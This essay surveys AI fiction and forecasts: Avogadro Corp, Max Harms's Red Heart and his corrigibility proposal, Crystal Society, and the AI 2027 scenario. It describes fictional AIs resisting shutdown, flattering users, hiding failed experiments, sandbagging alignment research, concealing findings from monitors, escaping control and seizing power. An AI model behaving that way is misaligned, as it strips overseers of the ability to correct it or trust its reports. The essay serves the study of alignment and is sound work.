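The list is hard to fault if the program can already plan, but the novel is much less convincing about how ELOPe came to plan at all. To choose between two wordings, a program needs a record of which have worked, but to see that a barge is harder to raid than an office, it has to predict how people would respond to something they have never done before. A Goodreads reviewer who programs AI for games found too many leaps between "basic pattern recognition and true cause-effect analysis". Another cringed at the idea that Ryan could get from one to the other in one night by changing a table of rules.

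The plot can be partly defended, though Hertling doesn't do so. A large company's email archive contains many examples of people defending their projects' budgets, asking for servers, hiring contractors and going over a hostile manager's head. A program that copied what had worked for others might get through the first few steps without understanding them, but it would probably get stuck well before the armed barges.

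In his post, Hertling labels most of the book's inventions as real or as active research, but he marks the language optimiser itself "Made Up". He quotes Jacob Perkins, the chief technology officer of Weotta, who divided the optimiser's job into three parts: finding the topic of an email, working out which emails got good results, and writing new text. Perkins thought the second part was by far the hardest. It would take huge amounts of hand-checked data, and since readers differ, each topic would need a separate language model for each cluster of similar readers. With 1,000 topics and 20 clusters in each, that makes 20,000 models, which Perkins noted would explain why ELOPe needs so many servers.

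Engineers have since built something close to the part Hertling made up, using single large models that can write on almost any topic for almost any reader. AI agents that plan and act over many steps now exist too, but they took large teams years of deliberate work.

Hertling's forecasting method may explain why he is exact about servers but vague about the code. He extrapolates trends in hardware and advises against trying to predict advances in software. In the 1990s he used this method to predict that streaming video would become practical by 2005, the year YouTube arrived. He also used it to predict computers able to simulate human-level intelligence sometime between 2024 and 2050. When a fellow panellist objected that computing power alone would not solve the hard problems of AI, Hertling answered that progress comes quickly once enough talented people work on something. That is a fair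 answer, but it conflicts with his own plot, in which one tired man makes the breakthrough overnight.

### Fifth place in Yu's ranking

In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) ranked *Avogadro Corp* fifth among older stories for how closely it matched the AI that companies actually built. He gave each story 0 to 5 points for each of fifteen features of real AI development. Five features concern how people created the AI, such as its training data and the use of human feedback. Six concern its capabilities, and four concern its deployment, including the economics and the use of AI as an agent.

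| Work | Creation (of 10) | Capabilities (of 10) | Deployment (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
| Robert A. Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
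| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

Hertling gets full marks for training data, because ELOPe learns from a vast record of what people wrote and the results. He also does very well on deployment, where Yu praises his depiction of software using the systems a company already owns. He gets no points for creative work or scientific discovery, and one point for uneven competence, which is the tendency of real systems to be brilliant at one task and poor at the next.

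The order of the first five means little. The totals fit a formula in which creation counts for 40 per cent, capabilities for 35 and deployment for 25. One more point for any creation feature except training data, where it already has full marks, would lift *Avogadro Corp* from fifth place to second. Weighting the three categories equally would also put it second, at least among these five works. The points are Yu's own judgements, and a second judge scoring the same stories independently could easily differ by a point on some features.

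Yu also chose his features by looking at existing AI, then searched old stories for them. This is a reasonable way to find resemblances, but it can't show that an author had a reliable method of prediction, because with enough stories, some will match by luck. Yu agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts. None of his fifteen features concerns whether an AI resists correction or whether anyone can switch it off. Hertling earned his sixty points for the email program and the company around it, and would have earned nearly as many if ELOPe had let Ryan shut it down.

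## Red Heart (2025): an obedient AI in a secret Chinese laboratory

In *Red Heart*, Max Harms imagines an AI whose only goal is to let the person in charge correct it, unlike ELOPe, which defends its one instruction against everybody, including the man who wrote it. Harms gives this AI to a government in a hurry. He has been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2017. The AI's design is his own, and MIRI's staff profile *Max Harms* lists it as the main focus of his research.

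### Chen Bai goes home

The story opens in October 2023, in an alternate history that diverges from ours around 2018. The Chinese government has decided that AGI is a military technology and has spent years secretly building one, on roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project. Chen Bai, who left China years ago, returns to work on it as an alignment expert. He is secretly working for the CIA, which wants the project's research and may want him to sabotage the AI. According to the publisher's description in NetGalley's *Red Heart* (2025), the Americans offer him revenge in return.

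The laboratory is deep in the mountains of Guizhou, in south-west China, and everything in it is new, including Bai's flat. He sees no family or old friends, works most of his waking hours and weighs every remark. He expects to find a terrible weapon but meets Yunna, the world's first AGI, who seems to promise a harmonious future.

When Bai first gets to talk to Yunna, he gives her two short intelligence tests. When the book came out, the best public models could pass the easier one but not the harder. The podcaster Liron Shapira tried the book's test on ChatGPT and was surprised by how badly it did, though Shapira expected, in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, that a model would pass within a year or two. The tests measure Yunna's intelligence, but Bai's job is to make sure of what she wants, which is much harder to test.

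Bai is a spy who keeps his place by sounding like a loyal engineer, and a good spy behaves like one until he gets his chance. An AI that had learned to please its trainers while having a different goal would pass its checks in the same way. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Harms told Shapira that some readers had noticed the parallel. It isn't exact, because engineers can try methods on an AI that Bai's employers can't use on him. They can try to copy it, put the copies through a thousand staged temptations and examine its internal workings.

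As Bai grows closer to Yunna, he begins to worry that both governments see her as only a tool. He has to choose between the country that raised him, the Americans, and Yunna, who promises to heal both him and society. About halfway through, he stops being careful. A friend, a boss and a love interest, until then little more than pawns, turn out to have views of their own.

In *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, Lunt praised Harms for leaving out the bioweapons and mind control that put people off stories about AI. The book has drones, but they are primitive and matter little. It ends in neither utopia nor extinction, and Harms makes plain how much a good outcome depends on luck. By the end, Yunna's builders believe they have probably made her corrigible. One commenter on Lunt's piece guessed that they were about 80 per cent sure and found that realistic. But the commenter also pointed out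 that we can't infer from their confidence how confident we should be, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, would still think the AI probably wasn't corrigible if he were in their place.

### The race from both sides

Harms first planned a story about an American project with a Chinese spy inside it. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this idea bored him because it was full of the Bay Area engineers he sees every day, so he swapped the countries. To write about China, he read memoirs, novels, histories, and books on espionage and daily life. The swap also means that American readers see their own government infiltrate another country's project.

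Neither China nor the West is waiting for proof that AGI is safe. The Chinese project exists to get ahead of the West, and the CIA wants a spy in Guizhou because China may be ahead. Many of Yunna's builders want an AI that does good, as do many engineers in California. Each group can justify not slowing down by saying it doesn't trust the other.

Bai's mission makes this worse. A laboratory with a year's lead can spend ten months on tests and still finish first. If a spy sends its research abroad and cuts its lead to three months, the same tests will make it lose the race. The theft would also give the Americans a design they had not tested themselves and a reason to hurry, because they would know how far the Chinese had got.

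Harms thinks it is "incredibly stupid" to argue that we must build AGI first in case somebody bad does, and he wrote the book partly to criticise that argument. He worries that readers will take away the opposite lesson. That would be understandable, because a supporter of an American crash programme might well write a novel about a secret Chinese project that has overtaken America. But nobody has been able to confirm the AI's goals, and that would still be true if the CIA had it.

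He has described the premise both as plausible and as unrealistic. He told Shapira that heavy Chinese investment in a central AGI project was "pretty plausible", since the Chinese state is good at concentrating resources. He told 80,000 Hours that the Communist Party doesn't take AGI, or its safety, seriously enough to build anything like Yunna, and that China seemed more interested in following quickly than in leading. The two statements are compatible if he means that China could have done this but did not. He began the book in late 2024, and while he was writing it the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's, which made him feel that real events were getting ahead of his story.

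The novel is weaker at conveying the pace of the race. Characters mention that Yunna is improving fast, but she rarely surprises her trainers by doing something she used to find hard, so readers have to take much of the urgency on trust.

### Yunna and the secret

In one scene, Bai says something embarrassing to Yunna and asks her not to tell her principal, the man she answers to. Yunna replies that she will tell him, and will also report that Bai tried to keep it secret. Lunt remembered the scene because it breaks the rules people expect in a private conversation. Bai is a spy, so her reply also warns him that he can't confide in her at all.

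Yunna passes on gossip without being ordered to, because her principal can't correct what he doesn't know about, and he would want to know if a member of staff asked the AI to hide things. She is open with Bai too. She could have promised him she would keep quiet, reported him anyway and gone on collecting his secrets. That might have been more useful to her principal in the short run, but if she lied smoothly to everyone else, he would have reason to wonder whether she was lying to him too.

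Bai couldn't get privacy with a trick like Forbin's in *Colossus*, because Yunna would report the request to her principal. Colossus watches people for its own purposes, while Yunna does so for her principal, but being watched is much the same either way.

Harms takes the word "principal" from economics, where it means someone who delegates work to an agent. An employer can usually keep control of employees because the employer can fire them, but that stops working once the agent is far more capable than the principal, as a superintelligence would be. Harms calls an agent corrigible if, even then, it keeps its principal informed, in charge and able to fix the agent's mistakes. His closest human example is a very good personal assistant, who refers decisions to the boss when they are the boss's to make and mentions facts the boss may not know. Such an assistant would also fetch a cup of coffee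 without asking a long list of questions first, so part of the skill is telling large matters from small ones.

Corrigibility requires more than an off switch or obedience. Harms gave 80,000 Hours an example that could have come from the novel. A principal orders the AI to shut down, unaware that a spy in the server room is waiting to tamper with it as soon as it goes down. An obedient AI would just shut down, while a corrigible one would tell him about the spy first. It must then shut down even if he ignores the warning, because otherwise it could put off every shutdown by finding something else to warn him about.

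Harms also distinguishes a corrigible AI from one that is merely too weak to resist being changed. People could change OpenAI's GPT-5, the newest version of ChatGPT when he spoke, only because it couldn't stop them. The difference would show only once an AI was strong enough to resist.

### Corrigibility and nothing else

The obvious way to build a useful AI that accepts correction is to give it a useful goal and add corrigibility as a condition. In 2015, researchers at MIRI tried a small version of this, looking for an agent that would pursue a task but let people switch it off. The difficulty was deciding how much value the agent should place on being shut down. Suppose it expects 100 points from finishing its task. If shutdown is worth nothing, it gains by blocking the switch. If shutdown is worth 150, it gains by pressing the switch itself or frightening somebody into pressing it. It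 is indifferent only if shutdown is worth exactly 100, and that figure has to change whenever its prospects change. The researchers did get an indifferent agent by a rather contrived method, but concluded that the method was not robust.

Harms blames the task, since any goal besides corrigibility gives the AI a reason to resist. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), the opening essay of a series, therefore proposed training the AI for corrigibility alone, or "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) restated the idea for the large general-purpose models that companies now build.

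Harms argues that an AI whose only goal is corrigibility would still carry out requests. In his example, a hungry man tells his AI that he made a mistake when he built it, because he wanted one that was corrigible and also ordered him lunch. The man has pointed out a flaw, the AI's goal is to help him correct its flaws, and the easiest correction is to order lunch. A plain request for lunch works the same way. On this view, obedience follows from corrigibility, and so does most of the honesty and helpfulness that companies try to train in separately.

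A single goal may also be easier to teach. Harms compares training an AI with building a ship. A builder who works from a list that includes a mast and a watertight hull may launch a ship that capsizes, because the list left out stability. A builder who understands that every item serves seaworthiness can fill in what is missing. Harms hopes that an AI shown many examples of shutdown, candour and caution would find the principle behind them. Human values make a much longer list, and philosophers still disagree about what principle unifies them.

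The most important part of the proposal is how it handles mistakes, because Harms expects the first attempt to fall short. An AI with slightly wrong values has a reason to protect them, but one that is slightly less corrigible than intended still mostly wants its makers to find the fault. Its makers could keep it weak and confined, look for cases where it resists or hides something, train it on those cases and repeat, raising its abilities only slowly. Harms called this a basin of attraction, because an AI that started out close to corrigible would tend to become more so.

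Harms told 80,000 Hours to imagine an AI that cares 99 per cent about corrigibility and 1 per cent about making paperclips. If each goal is scored from 0 to 1, the AI gets close to 1 by staying in the laboratory and doing fairly well at both, but only 0.01 by escaping to make paperclips, so it stays. But if the value it places on paperclips has no upper limit, and escaping would yield a thousand times as many, the paperclips are worth 10 points and it leaves. A small flaw is therefore safe only if there is a limit to how much the AI can value the unwanted goal, and its makers would have to check this without knowing what the goal was. Harms says that nobody can know which goal would prevail.

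He advises companies building superintelligence to stop, and puts the chance of catastrophe on the present course at roughly 80 to 95 per cent. If they won't stop, he offers corrigibility as "the least stupid thing" to aim for, and thinks it might leave ten problems to solve instead of eleven.

### What nobody had tried

In October 2025, Harms told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no test that scored models on corrigibility in his sense and no attempt to train a model for corrigibility alone. Anthropic had included some related principles in the constitution it uses to train Claude, but it combined them with many others, and Harms warns against that kind of mixture.

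Some of the missing work is small enough for a single researcher, who could write a set of situations, decide how a corrigible agent would act in each, and score existing models against the answers. Harms would also like to briefly explain corrigibility to many ordinary people and ask them what a corrigible agent would do in various situations. If their answers varied widely, corrigibility would probably be several ideas under one name. Agreement would be encouraging, but it would show only that people can grasp the concept, not that training can put it into a machine.

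There is a serious reason to doubt that it can. To become good at almost anything, an AI has to learn to protect itself and hold on to what it needs, but a corrigible AI has to make an exception for one person. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system on arithmetic until it understands addition, and then getting it to say that 222 plus 222 makes 555. It might give that answer in training and drop it when the problems change. Harms accepted that this pressure exists but didn't know whether it was stronger than the pull of his basin, and nobody had measured either.

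Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who debated Harms on Shapira's programme, agrees that corrigibility is the right thing to want but objects to the plan of finding and patching faults. He argues that training settles on whatever is simplest for the network, which may not be what a person finds simple. Harms replied that corrigibility is at least much simpler than morality, and that even simpler goals, such as making as many diamonds as possible, would kill everyone.

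But he conceded a weakness in the basin analogy. A marble rolls downhill by itself in small steps, while an AI changes because engineers change it, and a little more training can change its behaviour a lot. For example, a model that can't multiply three-digit numbers may suddenly be able to. The next patch could therefore move the AI out of the basin. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025, goes further and argues that the original idea of corrigibility contains no basin. It compares a corrigible AI to someone who keeps to moral rules even when breaking one would do more good. Anyone who fully trusts their own judgement will break the rule, so the AI would have to stay permanently unsure of some of its reasoning while growing confident about everything else.

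Harms had also tried to write corrigibility down as a formula. He later found that it would reward an agent for taking over the Earth, and added a note to his series saying that the formula had "failed catastrophically".

The race in *Red Heart* matters because the method depends on patience. Harms guesses that the method would fail when a laboratory sees its AI behave well in tests, assumes that this behaviour reflects the AI's underlying goals, and releases it too early. The race gives Yunna's builders a strong incentive to make that mistake.

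### Obedient to whom?

If Yunna works as designed, the danger comes from the man who commands it rather than from the AI itself. Harms acknowledges that a corrigible AI leaves moral judgement to its principal. If the principal asked for a bioweapon, the AI should check several times that he understood the consequences, and then build it. It would refuse a member of the public who asked for the same weapon, because the principal presumably doesn't want strangers to have one.

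So a great deal depends on whether the AI knows who its principal is. Today's models can't easily verify a message that appears to come from the head of the company. Harms would train an AI to treat such a message as evidence that might be false. That would help against impostors, but not against someone who takes the principal's family hostage or replaces him, and the more obedient the AI is, the more reason people have to try.

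Having one principal keeps an AI's orders clear, but he may be or become cruel, and he will eventually fall ill or die. Tyrants have always needed soldiers and clerks to carry out their orders, and have sometimes been stopped when enough of them refused. A principal whose AI can do that work no longer needs their consent. This is the strongest reason to be uneasy about Yunna, and it would apply to a principal of any nationality.

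Harms only sketches an alternative, in which various governments would choose a small group, perhaps five people, for their wisdom and stability. The AI would obey the group's consensus, and courts or other institutions would settle the members' disputes. The difficulty is what the AI should do when the five disagree. If it obeys only unanimous orders, one worried member can't stop it when the other four want it to continue, but if it obeys any member, the rashest of the five controls it. A better rule would require all five to agree before the AI starts something and let any one of them stop it. A single bribed or stubborn member could then keep the AI switched off, which might be acceptable in peacetime but would be hard to defend while a rival's AI was still running.

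Yunna's candour would also cause trouble in a committee. If one of the five asked her something in confidence and she told the rest, nobody could consult her freely. If she kept quiet, she would be helping one of her principals hide things from the others.

Making everyone the principal is fairer but removes a safeguard. Harms told 80,000 Hours that an AI that answers to all of humanity has no outside users to refuse, so the stranger who wants a bioweapon becomes one of the people in charge. *Red Heart* deals with these questions only briefly, suggesting that we may have to give up on letting large numbers of people influence the leading AI.

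A reviewer of *0. CAST* admired the series but worried that corrigibility would concentrate power too much. The reviewer thought that training AIs on a constitution might produce a better world if alignment turned out not to be very hard. Some invented numbers show why the difficulty matters. Suppose training an AI to have good values works 5 per cent of the time, training it to be corrigible works 30 per cent of the time, and a corrigible AI has an even chance of getting a decent principal. Corrigibility then leads to a good outcome 15 per cent of the time, three times as often as good values. If training is easier, and works 40 per cent of the time for good values and 70 per cent for corrigibility, good values lead to a good outcome more often, by 40 per cent to 35. People should therefore lean towards obedience if they think alignment is nearly impossible, but worry more about who gives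 the orders if they think it is manageable.

### What readers disputed

Lunt found *Red Heart* more believable than other recent stories of AI disaster, including *AI 2027*, but did not believe in Yunna's corrigibility, because teaching an AI to be corrigible looked as hard as teaching it any other value, which nobody knows how to do. In the comments, another reader objected that developers clearly can instil some goals, and that an AI which mostly wanted to be corrigible would help to overcome any part of it that didn't. Lunt answered that this was no use until somebody could make any part of an AI want corrigibility. Harms answers this kind of doubt as he answered Gillen, by arguing that corrigibility is a simpler goal than the alternatives and that a near miss might be recoverable. The novel can't show whether he is right, since he decided how corrigible Yunna would be.

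Readers also disagreed about how strange she should be. Yunna is very human, and she is already a coherent, general intelligence when Bai meets her, so the reader doesn't see her develop from something like a chatbot. One friendly reviewer found her believable largely because she was so human. Harms thinks most fiction makes the opposite mistake of depicting AIs as cold and logical, which real language models are not. But he also complains about fictional AIs that are "basically humans" with superficial differences, and says that researchers like him can show how odd these systems are. By that standard, Yunna's report to her principal may be her best moment, because a human friend would have kept the secret.

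Harms had in mind a model about the size of a "GPT-6.5", and he asked Lunt whether the AI seemed too strong for that. Lunt's only complaint was that she arrived too early. Shapira wanted a sudden and more dramatic intelligence explosion, but Harms told him that he had deliberately kept to small steps from existing technology.

The sharpest dispute was about the book's portrait of China. One commenter called it inaccurate and said a scene in which Bai sincerely discusses moral philosophy with his Party boss was "actually insane". Some heavy drinking after work, the commenter said, would at least have made it more plausible. Lunt, who claimed no knowledge of the subject, had assumed from the small details that Harms had lived in China. Harms asked for more criticism and replied that several Chinese people had read the book before publication and found it broadly authentic. One was Alexis Wu,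 a historical linguist and translator who grew up in China, and another accused Harms of having a secret Chinese co-author.

This evidence is thin on both sides. The critic gave one example, and the author chose the readers who praised him. NetGalley prints some of the praise under the name Zhang San, which Chinese speakers use much as Americans use John Doe, so it may be a pseudonym. The talk with the boss also helps explain the novel's ideas. Harms told Shapira that much of the book came from noticing a link between corrigibility and Confucianism, and one character justifies himself by the Rectification of Names, the Confucian teaching that order depends on people living up to their titles, so that a minister acts as a minister should. That comes close to describing Yunna. Two officials who never spoke openly about such things might be more realistic, but readers would have to find the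 connection themselves.

### Crystal Society: a machine tells the story

Harms's earlier novel *Crystal Society*, which he began in 2014, is the first in a trilogy and is told from inside an AI. Engineers load the AI's software onto a crystal that serves as an android's supercomputer. Without the engineers fully realizing it, the AI splits into several minds that share the body and compete to control it. One wants to do the most creative thing possible, and another the most persuasive. Harms compares them to the voices in a girl's head in the Pixar film *Inside Out*. At the time, most people who thought about the subject expected a single AI to take over, and he wanted to see what several would do to each other.

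The narrator is Face, whose goal is to win as much esteem and respect from humans as she can. She is held in a laboratory and has to work out how to escape human control, with rivals in her own head. Because she tells the story, the reader can compare what she says to people with why she says it. The reader can't do this with Asimov's Machines or ELOPe. When Face is charming and helpful, the reader knows she is doing it for esteem. Few other works of fiction show so clearly how a misaligned AI could behave well for a long time.

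A narrator like this also makes the problem look easier than it is. Face explains her reasons in clear English, while a real network's reasons are spread over billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Readers may also grow fond of her over a few hundred pages. She wants humans to think well of her and is telling her story to humans, so readers have some reason to doubt her account even though they hear her thoughts.

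## AI 2027 (2025): a forecast written as a story with two endings

Unlike *Red Heart*, which takes place in an alternative past, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is set in the near future, so later events can prove it wrong. It dates its story month by month and gives test scores, revenues and amounts of computing power that anyone could check later. In the story, an American company automates its own research and then finds signs that its best AI is working against it. A committee has to decide whether to stop using the AI, and the story has a separate ending for each decision.

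### How the authors made it

Daniel Kokotajlo left his governance job at OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it livelier. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario alone in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In it he correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though he also got many things wrong.

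AI 2027 began as separate forecasts of how much computing power companies would have, when an AI would match the best programmers, how fast research would go after that, what goals the AIs would acquire, and how well companies would guard their secrets. The team then wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next. When they reached the end, they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a crisis, and took comments from more than a hundred people.

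For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends in straight lines. From 2027 it forecasts faster progress, because by then AIs do much of the AI research. It measures this speedup with a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a company with AI help makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at the usual rate. So when the multiplier reaches 10, overall progress is only about five times as fast (half of 10 plus half of 1).

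### From clumsy agents to Agent-4

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that bungle simple errands. The leading American company, which the authors call OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, concentrates on AIs that help with AI research, since each one speeds up the development of the next. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent and gathers its chips beside the world's largest nuclear power plant. China is still short of chips, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. They copy it from about 25 servers at once, taking roughly 4 per cent from each, in under two hours.

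In March, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which can do the work of the best human programmers much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, yet research on algorithms goes only four times faster than it would without AI, because experiments still take time and extra code helps less and less. Earlier models wrote out their reasoning in English, but Agent-3 passes long strings of numbers back to itself, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", so researchers have to ask it what it was thinking. It flatters its users and covers up failed experiments. Training makes both less common, but nobody can tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or has learned to lie better.

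By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's progress on algorithms every week. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at hard tasks and could check its honesty only in a few areas. As a result, Agent-4 wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it sees the company's rules much as an ambitious chief executive sees regulations. OpenBrain is about to ask Agent-4 to design its successor, so instead of trying to escape, Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to itself.

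OpenBrain notices because it still uses the older Agent-3 to test Agent-4. Random noise in a network should make its work worse, but Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when noise is added, as though it had been putting effort into doing that research badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover, but the probes give false alarms too, so none of this is proof. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more, but DeepCent is two months behind. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and in October a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to stop using Agent-4.

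### Two votes, two endings

In the ending written first, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Engineers make some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 and gives it a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust by being useful and keeping alarming evidence from its members, and within months it is advising most senior officials.

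In 2028 Agent-5 warns the American military about terrifying Chinese weapons, while DeepCent's AI gives the Chinese the same warning about America. After a huge arms build-up, the two AIs propose peace. Under the treaty, both countries will replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that is supposed to want everyone to flourish. The treaty is really a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 wants their land for factories and solar panels, so it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. It later engineers human-like creatures that sit in imitation offices and approve of whatever it does.

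In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about the same piece of work and get contradictory answers. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inside of a neural network and had hidden this. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which thinks in English and makes research on algorithms 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its plans. By January 2028 the researchers have used what they read to train Safer-2, which has the goals they intended. Each later model helps to check the next.

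The President protects OpenBrain's lead by making its American rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. The Chinese AI, still misaligned, secretly offers to betray its government to Safer-4 in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The treaty that follows is much like the one in the first ending, except that Safer-4 reports the whole negotiation truthfully to the White House. In 2030 a bloodless coup planned by the AIs brings down the Chinese Communist Party, and people begin to settle the solar system.

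Two committee members changing their minds makes the difference between extinction and a settled solar system. This is a memorable way to show that a decision matters, but it exaggerates what the vote achieves. The vote gives OpenBrain time, outside experts and a model whose thoughts people can read. It doesn't guarantee that researchers will find a reliable training method within three months, and *AI 2027* acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. The better ending therefore depends on luck as well as the vote. If the method had taken two years, DeepCent would probably have overtaken OpenBrain, and the committee would have had to vote again in a worse position.

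The two endings also differ in how likely the authors thought they were. The authors wrote the first by following what seemed most plausible. For the second, they looked for a way from the same October to a world where humans remain in control, and found this harder. A reader could easily think the endings are equally likely, because the website offers them as a choice under the heading "Choose Your Ending".

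The good ending is not entirely good either, because a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful AIs in the world, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether its members give that power back. *Red Heart* has the same danger, since everything depends on the man whom the obedient Yunna serves. The authors think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't recommend either ending as a plan.

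Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed the extinction ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He thought the plot gave AI's new powers to only one side, when people could also use them to defend themselves, including against biological weapons. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in this ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so an AI that people bought for their defence would be no more trustworthy than Agent-5. His reply holds if alignment fails everywhere, but Buterin's objection stands if some laboratories can align AIs about as capable as the leader's.

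### What the story adds and what it hides

A forecast of computing power can't show that having a rival two months behind would settle an argument about safety. For October 2027, *AI 2027* had to specify who hears the warning, who is allowed to stop the company, and what those people are afraid of. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is still valuable to work through the details and offer specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

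Working out a plot in detail sometimes shows that it requires less than critics suppose. Many people doubt that a machine could talk anybody into anything, and the authors aren't sure of it either. But after writing out how Agent-5 gains influence, they think the plot would work even if it were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that the AI is safe and it gives them good advice.

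AI 2027 narrates 2029 in the same confident tone as 2025. In boxes beside the text, however, it says that the forecast is much less firmly grounded after 2026, and that the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Much of the plot also depends on a guess that AI companies will adopt neuralese, which lets an AI reason in vectors instead of words. Another box notes that the leading companies had not adopted it, as far as its writers knew, and that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English. Readers who skip the boxes will miss these caveats. Each added detail also makes the story as a whole less likely, even if the detail feels natural.

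### The curve behind the date

The dates depend on when an AI becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming job that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. AI 2027 bases its estimate partly on the work of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person, and calls this the AI's "time horizon". The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 suggests that the doublings might keep getting faster. If they did, by March 2027 AIs would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person years.

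The forecast depends heavily on how much quicker each doubling is than the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI can manage tasks of 15 minutes in March 2025, and that this horizon takes four months to double. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon reaches 16 hours, or two working days, by March 2027. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 100 hours by the same date. If each takes 15 per cent less, it reaches about 4,600 hours, more than two working years, and the formula gives an infinite horizon less than three months later. A few years of noisy data can't reliably distinguish these cases.

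The authors later accepted much of this criticism. In a delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and it is unclear what time horizon, if any, would mean that programming is fully automated.

When *AI 2027* (2025) came out, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the people METR had timed were much worse at the tasks than the programmers who maintain the software. If so, a task that METR counts as eight hours long might take an expert far less time, and an AI that completes it has achieved less than it seems. A commenter who defended the forecast accepted this point and said it was a reason to put less weight on METR's figures, but rejected the critic's other claim, that AIs were not improving at hour-long tasks, because the critic's own graph showed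 that they were.

The authors also made a mistake in the curve they first published, which their model had not produced correctly. They replaced it in December 2025. AI systems' time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a correct curve, but only 0.66 times the pace shown by the original. Anyone who checked progress against the original graph would have thought AI was well behind schedule when it was on time.

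The project has since added two other methods, and prefers the one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the second-quarter update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, and that programming would be fully automated when AI made them 20 times faster. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028 when counted from July 2026. The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three give similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence, but it is a weak reason, because the same few people chose the numbers for each method and say they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

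### Why 2027?

Kokotajlo and Lifland later wrote in a note that the authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035 when the scenario came out. A median here is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI has an even chance of having arrived. The year in the title is the mode, the single most likely year, which can differ from the median by years. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

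A month-by-month story can't express that spread. The committee can vote on Agent-4 in October only if Agent-4 exists by then, so the authors had to choose one date. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, every author's median was later than 2027.

Many readers took the year in the title *AI 2027* as the authors' prediction for AGI, although a footnote explained that they mostly expected it later. A title without a year could have avoided some of this confusion. In November 2025 the authors moved the explanation to the opening page "to prevent misunderstandings", and in January 2026 they published a separate post to correct common ones.

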